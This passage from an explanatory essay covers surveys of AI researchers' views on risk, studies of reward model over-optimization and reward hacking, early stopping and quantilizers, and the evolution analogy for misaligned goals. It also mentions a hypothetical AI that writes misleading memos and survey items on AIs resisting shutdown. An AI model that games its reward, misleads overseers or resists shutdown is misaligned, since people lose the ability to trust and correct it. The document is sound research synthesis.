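The first column is only weak evidence for the idea. Vision and language researchers were nearly twice as likely as reinforcement learning researchers to reject the alignment argument, but the groups are small. About 12 of 21 people in vision rejected it, compared with about 6 of 20 in reinforcement learning. The gap is 27 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance, especially with twelve research areas to compare.

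The gap between those two groups nearly disappears in the second column. About 9 of 19 vision researchers rejected the instrumental argument, compared with 8 of 19 in reinforcement learning. Experience of training agents ought to matter most for this argument, because it is about agents that protect themselves. Roboticists rejected it slightly more often than either group, but there were only eight of them.

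The results also depend on how researchers are classified. The share of deep learning researchers who rejected the alignment argument was 35% when the team classified people by their web pages and 55% when it used their own descriptions of their work. The answers were the same, but the group shrank from 26 people to about 11 because many people whose web pages mention deep learning describe their work as something else. The share among reinforcement learning researchers was about 30% under both methods, which makes that figure somewhat more trustworthy.

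One person did most of the tagging and could see who had said what, and Gates did not check all of it. Gates also sometimes skipped questions that seemed likely to frustrate an interviewee.

Even if the gap on the alignment argument is real, daily work may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning researchers were more likely than others to have heard of AI safety and AI alignment, and vision researchers were less likely to have heard of AI safety. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments, and a university's rank has no clear connection to the kind of network a researcher trains. The team examined hundreds of pairs of variables and warned against treating individual correlations as significant, since some would look strong by chance.

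The interviews offer weak support at best for the idea that the type of system people build shapes their intuitions, but they don't rule it out. A better test would be to recruit a few hundred people from each area and ask them about the danger separately from the behaviour.

### Engineering and philosophy

Research area may explain less of the disagreement than people's views on how it is reasonable to predict the future. In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described two approaches to AI safety, which Field quotes at length. The engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or that are small but likely to grow. The philosophy approach starts from what AI might be like if it became extremely capable. It allows thought experiments that would be implausible for today's AI, and abstractions that leave out many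 details.

Gates's story about the memo belongs to the philosophy approach. No AI could run a company in 2022, so interviewees had to decide how seriously to take the scenario before they could judge the argument. Some who rejected the argument may have been rejecting this way of reasoning. Someone who says "I would need to see more progress first" hasn't necessarily found a mistake in the story.

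The engineering approach doesn't always lead to less worry. The neuroscientist had never heard of AI alignment but became fairly seriously worried by extrapolating from their own field. They pointed to adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that people would hardly notice but that make a network give a completely different answer. They expected this small problem in an existing system to become "much, much, much worse" in a general AI that dealt with people over long periods.

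Gates pointed out that this was a different problem from the one in the story. A classifier that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich fails at its job, while the AI that writes the misleading memo does its job too well. The neuroscientist replied that the example was only meant to show how easily such things go wrong. They agreed about the danger but pictured different failures, a difference that a survey recording only their agreement would have missed.

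The neuroscientist also used practitioners' experience to argue that advanced AI was far off. Every advance takes a lot of work, and any one of the steps still needed could set a ceiling on what current methods can do. Progress looked exponential in 2022, but "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". For example, suppose some ability starts at 1 and initially doubles every year, but it has a ceiling of 100:

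| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

With noisy data, the three curves are hard to tell apart after three years, but by the tenth year they are wildly different. The early data give almost no indication of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one, which is a good reason not to assume either that rapid progress will continue or that it will stop soon. People who are used to watching a loss curve flatten may find a ceiling more natural, but that curve tracks a single model, whereas people across a whole field keep starting new runs with better methods.

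The machine learning researcher David Duvenaud easily combined the two approaches. He told Gates, in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, that he had started with an elegant theory of probability and moved to deep learning reluctantly, because it worked so well despite being intellectually unsatisfying. He concluded that having a principled reason for a method is "a really easy way to fool yourself". Many practitioners distrust abstract arguments about AI risk for the same reason, since within living memory methods that nobody fully understood have outperformed elegant theories about how to build intelligence.

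Yet Duvenaud called his worries "pretty mainstream among AI safety people". He worried about machines that make themselves more powerful, and he compared people's future to that of monkeys, who lost any say in what happens to them when a slightly cleverer primate came along. He differed from the best-known theorists mainly in worrying just as much about governments. He feared a permanent dictatorship, which he thought could happen without AI but would be easier with it. This is one person's view, but it shows that someone can distrust elegant theories without thinking that AI is safe.

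Theorists and others who work on AI safety also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 safety experts about which views in the field are consensus and which are contested. The experts were more divided on some standard views than the interviewer had expected. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, and including people from there would probably have widened the range of views.

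### Where the groups differ most

Severin Field's survey of 111 experts grew out of Gates's interviews. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of the interviews, then turned the most common ones into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. The average ratings for seven of the statements follow, starting with the one on which safety researchers and academics differed most.

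| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
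| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups differ most on how much risk there is, whether people could stop a misbehaving AI, and how soon such an AI might exist. They differ much less on whether AI will have goals or try to preserve itself. This is the opposite of what one would have expected from the debates of 2008 to 2019. Academics on average leaned slightly towards thinking that self-preservation drives would emerge, and were close to neutral on whether people could always turn the AI off. Nearly all safety researchers thought people could not always do so.

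One explanation is that many practitioners accept that an AI might resist shutdown but expect the resistance to fail. In that case the dispute is more about how capable an optimizer would be, compared with the people and systems around it, than about what it would try to do. Zador made a similar argument in 2019, saying that people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them.

But the wording may explain some of the pattern. Two people could disagree about "always" while agreeing that a switch usually works. The full version of the last statement refers to drives that "spontaneously emerge", whereas Omohundro and Bostrom argued that self-preservation would follow from having almost any goal and planning well. A careful theorist might therefore give the statement a 3.

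The safety group is even smaller than it looks. All of its averages are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7, and 3.71 is 26 ÷ 7), so they probably come from seven people. The gap on turning AIs off is about three standard errors, which is large enough to be credible even with so few people. The gap on self-preservation is only 0.36 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. The true difference could be zero or more than a full point, so the small gap is not good evidence that the groups agree.

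Field found that the answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and that a misbehaving AI could be switched off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation drives and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. It isn't clear whether people wanted AGI soon because they thought it would be controllable, or whether wanting it soon led them to think so.

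The clusters overlap a good deal. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a person can think the public discussion is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on the problem.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains doubt

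Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Many respondents had not read much of it. When asked how well they knew various terms, 63% said they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, and the rest, about one in six, knew a little about it. The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.

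Familiarity with AI safety concepts was weakly associated with greater concern about AI risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

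Some of that difference comes from the safety researchers. With an average of 1.29, none of the seven can have agreed with the statement, and they were presumably all among the roughly 20 to 25 respondents who knew the term. Excluding them would raise the share who agreed from 15% to roughly 22%. The remaining gap is still sizeable, but the 22% represents only three or four people.

In Gates's interviews with a larger group of people who do not work on safety, about 41% had heard of AI alignment. Roughly 63% of those who had heard of it accepted the alignment argument, compared with about 53% of those who had not. The difference is smaller than one would expect if unfamiliarity were the main source of doubt, but by that point in the interview everyone had just heard the argument from Gates, so the comparison shows only that earlier exposure made little further difference.

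Correlations can't show whether reading about AI safety makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to read about it. Field also ran a small experiment, which is more informative. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The first text was Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the comment about neglected variables. The second and third were a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, served as a comparison.

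Readers found Russell's text the most plausible, but none of the texts changed people's views by much. The slight shift towards concern was too small to distinguish from chance. This counts against the simple explanation that people doubt the arguments because they haven't heard them. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they would change their minds after studying the arguments properly, because the texts took less than five minutes to read. The sample was also small. 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so only about 22 can have read each text.

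A longer conversation seems to have had more effect. Five or six months after the interviews, Gates's team asked 86 participants whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 42 of the 82 who replied said yes. About 60% of those who had rejected the alignment argument said yes, compared with about 45% of those who had accepted it. Twelve people said they had done something new at work as a result, and almost all of them had never heard of AI alignment before.

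However, the question didn't cover which way their beliefs had moved, so someone could have left the interview more convinced that the worry was misguided. None of the 13 people who had said at the time that they might be interested in working on long-term safety reported doing anything new.

Some people know the arguments well and remain unconvinced. *AI Safety Arguments*, an introduction to an online guide based on Gates's interviews, mentions a further 22 interviews with members of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The interviewer, Lukas Trötzmüller, chose sceptics, so the interviews can't show how common they are, but it would be odd to attribute their doubts to a lack of exposure to the arguments. In the 2019 debate, LeCun likewise rejected the argument after hearing it from Russell himself.

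One reader of the first eleven transcripts complained that people in AI safety tend to assume other researchers haven't thought about the issue, when many know the arguments and have "more nuanced views". Gates partly agreed. Five of the eleven interviewees had been chosen because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful, and they had thought unusually hard about alignment, but most people in the larger sample had not heard of alignment or thought much about AI fifty years ahead.

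Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains some of the doubt, particularly among people who have never considered the question, but much of the doubt remains after people hear them. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about some technical topics in machine learning, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. This doesn't show that they worry only because they lack that knowledge.

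### Why the headline numbers disagree

Surveys have produced very different figures for how worried AI researchers are. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. Gates reports that the median researcher in the 2016 survey put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Field reports that in a later round with thousands of respondents, about 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

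In a 2026 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. A February 2026 poll of AI safety leaders found a median risk estimate of 25%.

The survey questions differed too much for these figures to show that concern collapsed between 2016 and 2026, or that safety leaders are five times as worried as everyone else. Suppose a hundred researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 60% chance that it will flood public life with misinformation. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%. If they were asked for their single greatest worry, they might all name misinformation, and 0% would name extinction. Most would probably agree if they were asked, as in Field's survey, whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

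The surveys also asked different probability questions. AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of very capable AI, assuming somebody builds it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its worried and sceptical groups for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and their final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Someone who sees a 50% chance that such AI will exist early enough to do harm this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, would answer 10% to the first kind of question and 5% to the second.

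Survey results can also sound more or less alarming depending on how they are summarized. If sixty out of a hundred researchers answer 5% and forty answer 15%, a report can give the median as 5% or, much more alarmingly, say that 40% of researchers see more than a one in ten chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a leading machine learning researcher, has criticized the AI Impacts questions for adopting the point of view of people who already worry about existential risk. The criticism is fair, because someone who has never thought about extinction from AI still has to give a number when asked for one, and 5% is a natural choice for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". An open question about people's greatest worry avoids suggesting an answer, but it misses their lesser worries.

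People who lead AI safety organizations have usually chosen that work because they think the risk is high, so a high median estimate among them is weak evidence that they are right. The same applies to low estimates from people who chose to build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's study is more useful for understanding the disagreement because the institute asked both groups the same question and looked for the reasons behind their answers.

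None of these surveys asked respondents what kind of system they had in mind when they gave an estimate. Someone who answered 5% could have been imagining a language model with a few more tools or an agent that plans better than any human. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein instead asked people to rank existing AI models, animals and human organizations by how coherently they pursue goals.

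## Whether early stopping limits over-optimization, 2022 to 2026

A year before that survey, Sohl-Dickstein argued in an essay that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same phenomenon. The training loss is a proxy for performance on new examples, and when a network overfits, that performance gets worse while the training loss keeps falling. Sohl-Dickstein called this the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a proxy effectively enough makes the thing people care about worse than if they had done nothing.

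His examples ranged from schools that teach to the test to the theorists' old story of an AI-run factory that turns the solar system into paperclips. He wrote that the strong version was behind most of his personal fears about AI. Familiarity with overfitting can evidently make a practitioner either more or less likely to share the theorists' worry.

If the two phenomena are the same, remedies for overfitting should work on other proxies too. Sohl-Dickstein suggested several, including adding noise. For example, a popular school could award places by a lottery weighted towards its best-ranked applicants, which would give them less reason to perfect their applications. He called early stopping the most effective tool practitioners have against catastrophic overfitting, and compared it to suspending trading when share prices swing wildly. He also noted that making a model much bigger often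 helps, as in double descent, but thought it a terrible idea to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

In an online discussion of the same comparison, one reader objected that the standard examples of Goodhart's law include adversaries trying to break the proxy, while overfitting has none. The cobra breeders were trying to collect the bounty, but a classifier can mistake a snowy background for a dog without anyone trying to fool it.

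Developers can use held-out pictures with correct labels to decide when to stop training a classifier. When they train a chatbot against a reward model, they can hold out some human judgements too, but those judgements concern answers written before the training began. The optimized chatbot writes different answers, so somebody has to judge the new ones.

### The true score turns over

Judging checkpoints by human preference takes a lot of work. Suppose people prefer a chatbot's answers to reference answers 60% of the time at one checkpoint and 58% at a later one. Distinguishing that drop from chance at two standard errors would take about 4,800 comparisons at each checkpoint.

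Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of people. Their 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model defined what counted as a good answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

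They did the optimizing in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the weights never change. Reinforcement learning does change the weights. To measure how far either method had moved the model's behaviour, they used the KL divergence, which compares the new probability P(x) of each output with the old probability Q(x):

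KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The logarithms are natural. If a model that used to answer yes half the time now answers yes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to Yudkowsky's optimization power in different units.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gold score relative to the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

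best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying various curves on the data, not by deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the test to n = 60,000.

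For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β = 1.25, near best-of-12, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β = 2.5, near best-of-1,400. The last column shows the results for a better reward model, with a β of 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True score, β = 0.4 | True score, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
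| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 | 1.22 |

With β = 0.4, any setting from best-of-5 to best-of-30 achieves more than 90% of the highest possible score, so a developer doesn't need to stop at exactly the right point. But sampling 1,400 answers is useless with one reward model and ideal with the other. The proxy score keeps rising in both cases, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell which case applies.

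With the same α and β, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks later on this scale, at d ≈ 4.5, and returns to zero later, at d ≈ 12.2. But Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more of it to get the same effect.

Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a more capable model to exploit a proxy more thoroughly, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

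Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only have slowed the score's rise. For example, if longer answers are always better among the training examples, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit, and the optimized model will then write answers far longer than any in those examples.

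During training, developers often reduce the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, to keep the model from moving too far. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had an effect "akin to early stopping". Models that had moved the same distance got about the same gold score with or without the penalty. Early stopping and the ridge penalty are similarly related in ordinary training, though Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on their settings.

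Developers can also collect new judgements during training and update the reward model. If they do this k times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same, the formula predicts that the true score will be βd log k higher. This gives an estimate of how much LeCun's idea of a judge that keeps learning might help. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail if k is too large.

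The downturn can also occur without a separate reward model, in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods. Penalizing long answers did not eliminate the downturn and may have made it worse.

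The practitioner's remedy of early stopping therefore carries over in one important respect, because more optimization hurts after a certain point and it helps to stop before then. But Gao and colleagues could find that point because they had a gold model they could query as often as they liked. They also didn't expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

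### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for a stopping rule that works without a gold model in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first checked how common the downturn is in small artificial worlds, such as grids where an agent moves from square to square. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

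Their explanation is geometric. They treat each way of behaving as a point in a many-dimensional space, with coordinates for how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function gives the direction in which reward increases.

A two-dimensional example is a person walking around a room. The proxy increases towards the north and the true reward increases in a direction 40° east of north, so walking north improves both. Then the walker reaches a wall and, still trying to get further north, follows it in a direction 60° west of north. Each metre along the wall raises the proxy by cos 60° = 0.5, but it lowers the true reward by 0.17 because the walker is now moving at 100° to the direction in which the true reward increases.

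The stopping rule uses θ, the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The walker stops once the proxy gain per metre falls below sin θ. For θ = 40° the threshold is 0.64, so the walker stops at the wall. Let φ be the angle between the wall and north. In the worst case, the true direction lies θ to the other side of north, so following the wall lowers the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°. This happens exactly when cos φ, the proxy gain per metre along the wall, is less than sin θ.

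Practitioners already watch for a flattening curve, and the rule uses the same signal to decide when to stop. The proxy's gain per metre shrinks as optimization goes on, and under the rule, the walker stops when it falls below a threshold that depends on θ. The walker therefore has to know θ in advance. Someone who wrongly believed that θ was at most 20° would use a threshold of 0.34, keep following the wall, and lose true reward.

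The rule can also stop too soon. If the true direction were 40° *west* of north, each metre along the wall would have gained 0.94. Karwowski and colleagues report that the rule prevented every downturn in their experiments but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. If the assumed bound on θ is wrong, the result can be as bad as using no rule. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

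A loss of up to 44% is hard to justify if too much training would only make a chatbot write slightly worse poems, but it may be easy to justify for a system that controls a power station. Two people could accept the theorem and the measurements and still disagree about whether to use the rule, because they disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

### Rare errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty can be applied without knowing θ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether the penalty works depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. The paper treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

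Suppose that, among the starting model's answers, the chance of an error larger than t points is 1/t³. An error of more than 10,000 points then occurs once in a trillion answers. If training makes such errors occur once in a thousand answers and changes nothing else, the average proxy score rises by at least about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 because 99.9% of the answers are as before. If training instead makes errors of more than a million points occur once in ten thousand answers, the average rises by at least about 100 points, with a divergence of 0.003. The model can therefore get more reward with a smaller penalty by making rarer and larger errors, while the average true quality of its answers hardly changes.

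With light-tailed errors, a large rise in the average error requires a large divergence. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of one point, raising their average by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty allows quality to rise without limit, in which case there would be no reason to stop.

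"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimized model ends up no better than the starting one. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep increasing both reward and divergence than to find the shortcut. Capping the reward rules out the shortcut but can cause other problems. For example, an agent that trades shares under a capped reward has no incentive to take very large losses into account.

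Researchers tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, at least on text written by a language model. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35.

If reward models have light tails, the fall in true score that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality. In one of their examples, true quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about answers with quality above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre answers in between it has a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from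 a mediocre answer with a lucky error as from an excellent one. Very strong selection therefore picks mediocre answers, even though no error is heavy-tailed.

Measuring the tails is useful because heavy tails would show that a KL penalty can't be relied on. If the tails are light, researchers still have to find out how the errors relate to quality before they can rely on the penalty, and that requires judging quality independently of the proxy.

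### Choosing from the top instead of taking the best

Theorists have also proposed ways to optimize less. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from some ordinary way of choosing actions, such as imitating people, and ranks the possible actions by expected score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its original probability, rather than always taking the best one. This is fairly similar to Sohl-Dickstein's lottery for school places.

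With q = 1%, a quantilizer can make no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand, even if every disastrous action scores very highly. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a limit. In the heavy-tailed example, an error that occurred once in a trillion answers became a billion times as likely at a KL divergence of 0.02.

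Best-of-n sampling, which practitioners were already using, has the same property. In best-of-100, each answer is an ordinary draw from the starting model, so the procedure can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. The main difference is that a practitioner picks the n that gives the best results, while a theorist would pick q based on how much extra risk is tolerable.

The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also analysed an agent that picks at random from everything scoring above a threshold. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually gives the same average quality as no selection. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use, since a one-in-ten-thousand risk per decision adds up to about 10% over a thousand decisions. And it depends on knowing that ordinary behaviour is safe. That is plausible when a model imitates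 people doing familiar work, but nobody has the data to show it for an agent doing things no one has done before.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) generalize the theorists' case for optimizing less. They study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, as when a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, and an agent whose capabilities are limited by the right amount does valuable work.

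This curve is much like the one Gao and colleagues measured, but with capability instead of KL divergence on the horizontal axis. Practitioners could reply, as LeCun did in 2019, that they don't keep objectives fixed. Also, Marklund and colleagues prove only that a right amount exists, which is of limited help to someone who has to choose it.

### Tests on current models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data.

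Their theory imagines answers whose quality varies normally with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, people have compared at most 2M different answers, and nobody knows anything about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the average improvement can be no more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the developer is wasting data. If it is much larger, the extra optimization has no information to work with.

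The experiments closely fit the predicted dependence on M. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score as M went from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the fitted curve continues, raising the peak by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. More data only slightly postpones the point where a developer should stop.

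The bound explains why improvement stops but not why the true score then falls. To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that estimates quality as well as the data allow, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the true score on average. Real reward models estimate quality less accurately. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to locate the peaks in their experiments, and they have not yet tested the result with human judges or actual reinforcement learning.

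If the true score turns only once, a developer who sees it falling can stop without missing anything. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. It may fall before it rises, or never turn at all. But the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the answers in the top 1% by proxy score are good, the next 9% are bad, the next 40% are good and the bottom half are bad. The chance of ending up with a good answer is then

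(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This is 41% for a single answer, 63% for best-of-3, 29% for best-of-25 and 99% for best-of-500. As with double descent, someone who stopped at the first decline would miss the later improvement. The result probably requires that quality change direction at most once as the proxy score rises. The curves Gao and colleagues measured turned only once, so the exception may be rare. Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best stopping point, but it needs the true rewards for a sample of answers.

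Sometimes a better method makes early stopping less necessary. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n increased. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, accuracy kept improving over the range they tested. They could confirm that the penalty worked because anyone can check the answers to school mathematics problems.

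### The signal to stop

The clearest evidence of what developers do without such a check comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its products, a language model, to reason. For mathematics and programming, fixed rules could check the answers, so the team ran reinforcement learning for a long time. For general helpfulness, the team had to rely on learned reward models. It used them in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that more steps could lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

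That final stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6, so a short run against a learned proxy can be well worth doing. But a language model judges the answers in that test, and it may make some of the same errors as the reward model. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up reinforcement learning is an open challenge for tasks, such as writing, that lack a reliable reward.

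*EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping runs automatically when separate evaluation scores get worse. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimizing, and it flagged only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A detector that looked for a plateau in the loss, which is closer to ordinary practice, missed far more of the bad runs. Nobody has yet validated EvalStop on records of real training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches that a high reward-model score is not enough, and that developers must also test the finished system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts.

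Measurements have settled much of this question. Optimizing a learned proxy often makes the true score rise and then fall. The curve is regular enough to predict for a given method, and stopping in time avoids the fall. These results support both the practitioners' habit of stopping early and the theorists' claim that optimizing a proxy too far can do harm, not just waste effort.

Every method that finds the turning point, where optimization should stop, relies on information from outside the proxy. Gao and colleagues had a gold model, Karwowski and colleagues assumed a bound on the angle, and HedgeTune needs true rewards. Developers who have such information can stop close to the best point. Those who don't can stop very early, as DeepSeek did, though they may give up some performance.

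The models in these experiments also could affect the gold score only through the quality of their answers. Human judges are easier to mislead, since they may prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. In Gates's story about the AI that leaves facts out of its memos, the owners' approval would keep rising as the memos became more misleading, so a rule that stops training when approval falls would never stop it.

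## Whether gradient descent resembles evolution, 2022 to 2026

The experiments on over-optimization measured how well a model scored, but did not establish what goals, if any, a model acquires in training. Theorists who expect it to acquire the wrong goals usually point to evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. Many people who train models think this is the wrong comparison.

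### The argument from evolution

The best-known form of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Throughout prehistory, natural selection shaped human brains for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of a gene left in relatives as well as in offspring. Yet hardly anyone cares about it. People want sex, friends and sweet food, which used to go along with fitness, and they now use contraception and eat ice cream. So a process can select very hard for one thing and produce minds that want others. Gradient descent selects for a low loss or a high reward, and it too may produce a mind that wants something else.

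In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the gap might widen as AI improves, because experience corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. An animal that is wrong about where the river is goes thirsty, while one that likes sweetness for its own sake does fine as long as sweet things are nourishing. Competence should therefore carry over to new situations better than goals do. He adds that humans stayed roughly in line with fitness even after they took up farming, and departed from it in a late burst of technology. Someone testing people for fitness-seeking behaviour 5,000 years ago would have found little wrong.

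Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, restated the argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects AIs to come to want things that merely correlated with what training rewarded, and in "weird and specific ways", much as people like ice cream frozen but not melted. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly not aligned with ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a hostile review, quotes that passage. The reviewers have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics, they write, say its work will destroy the world.

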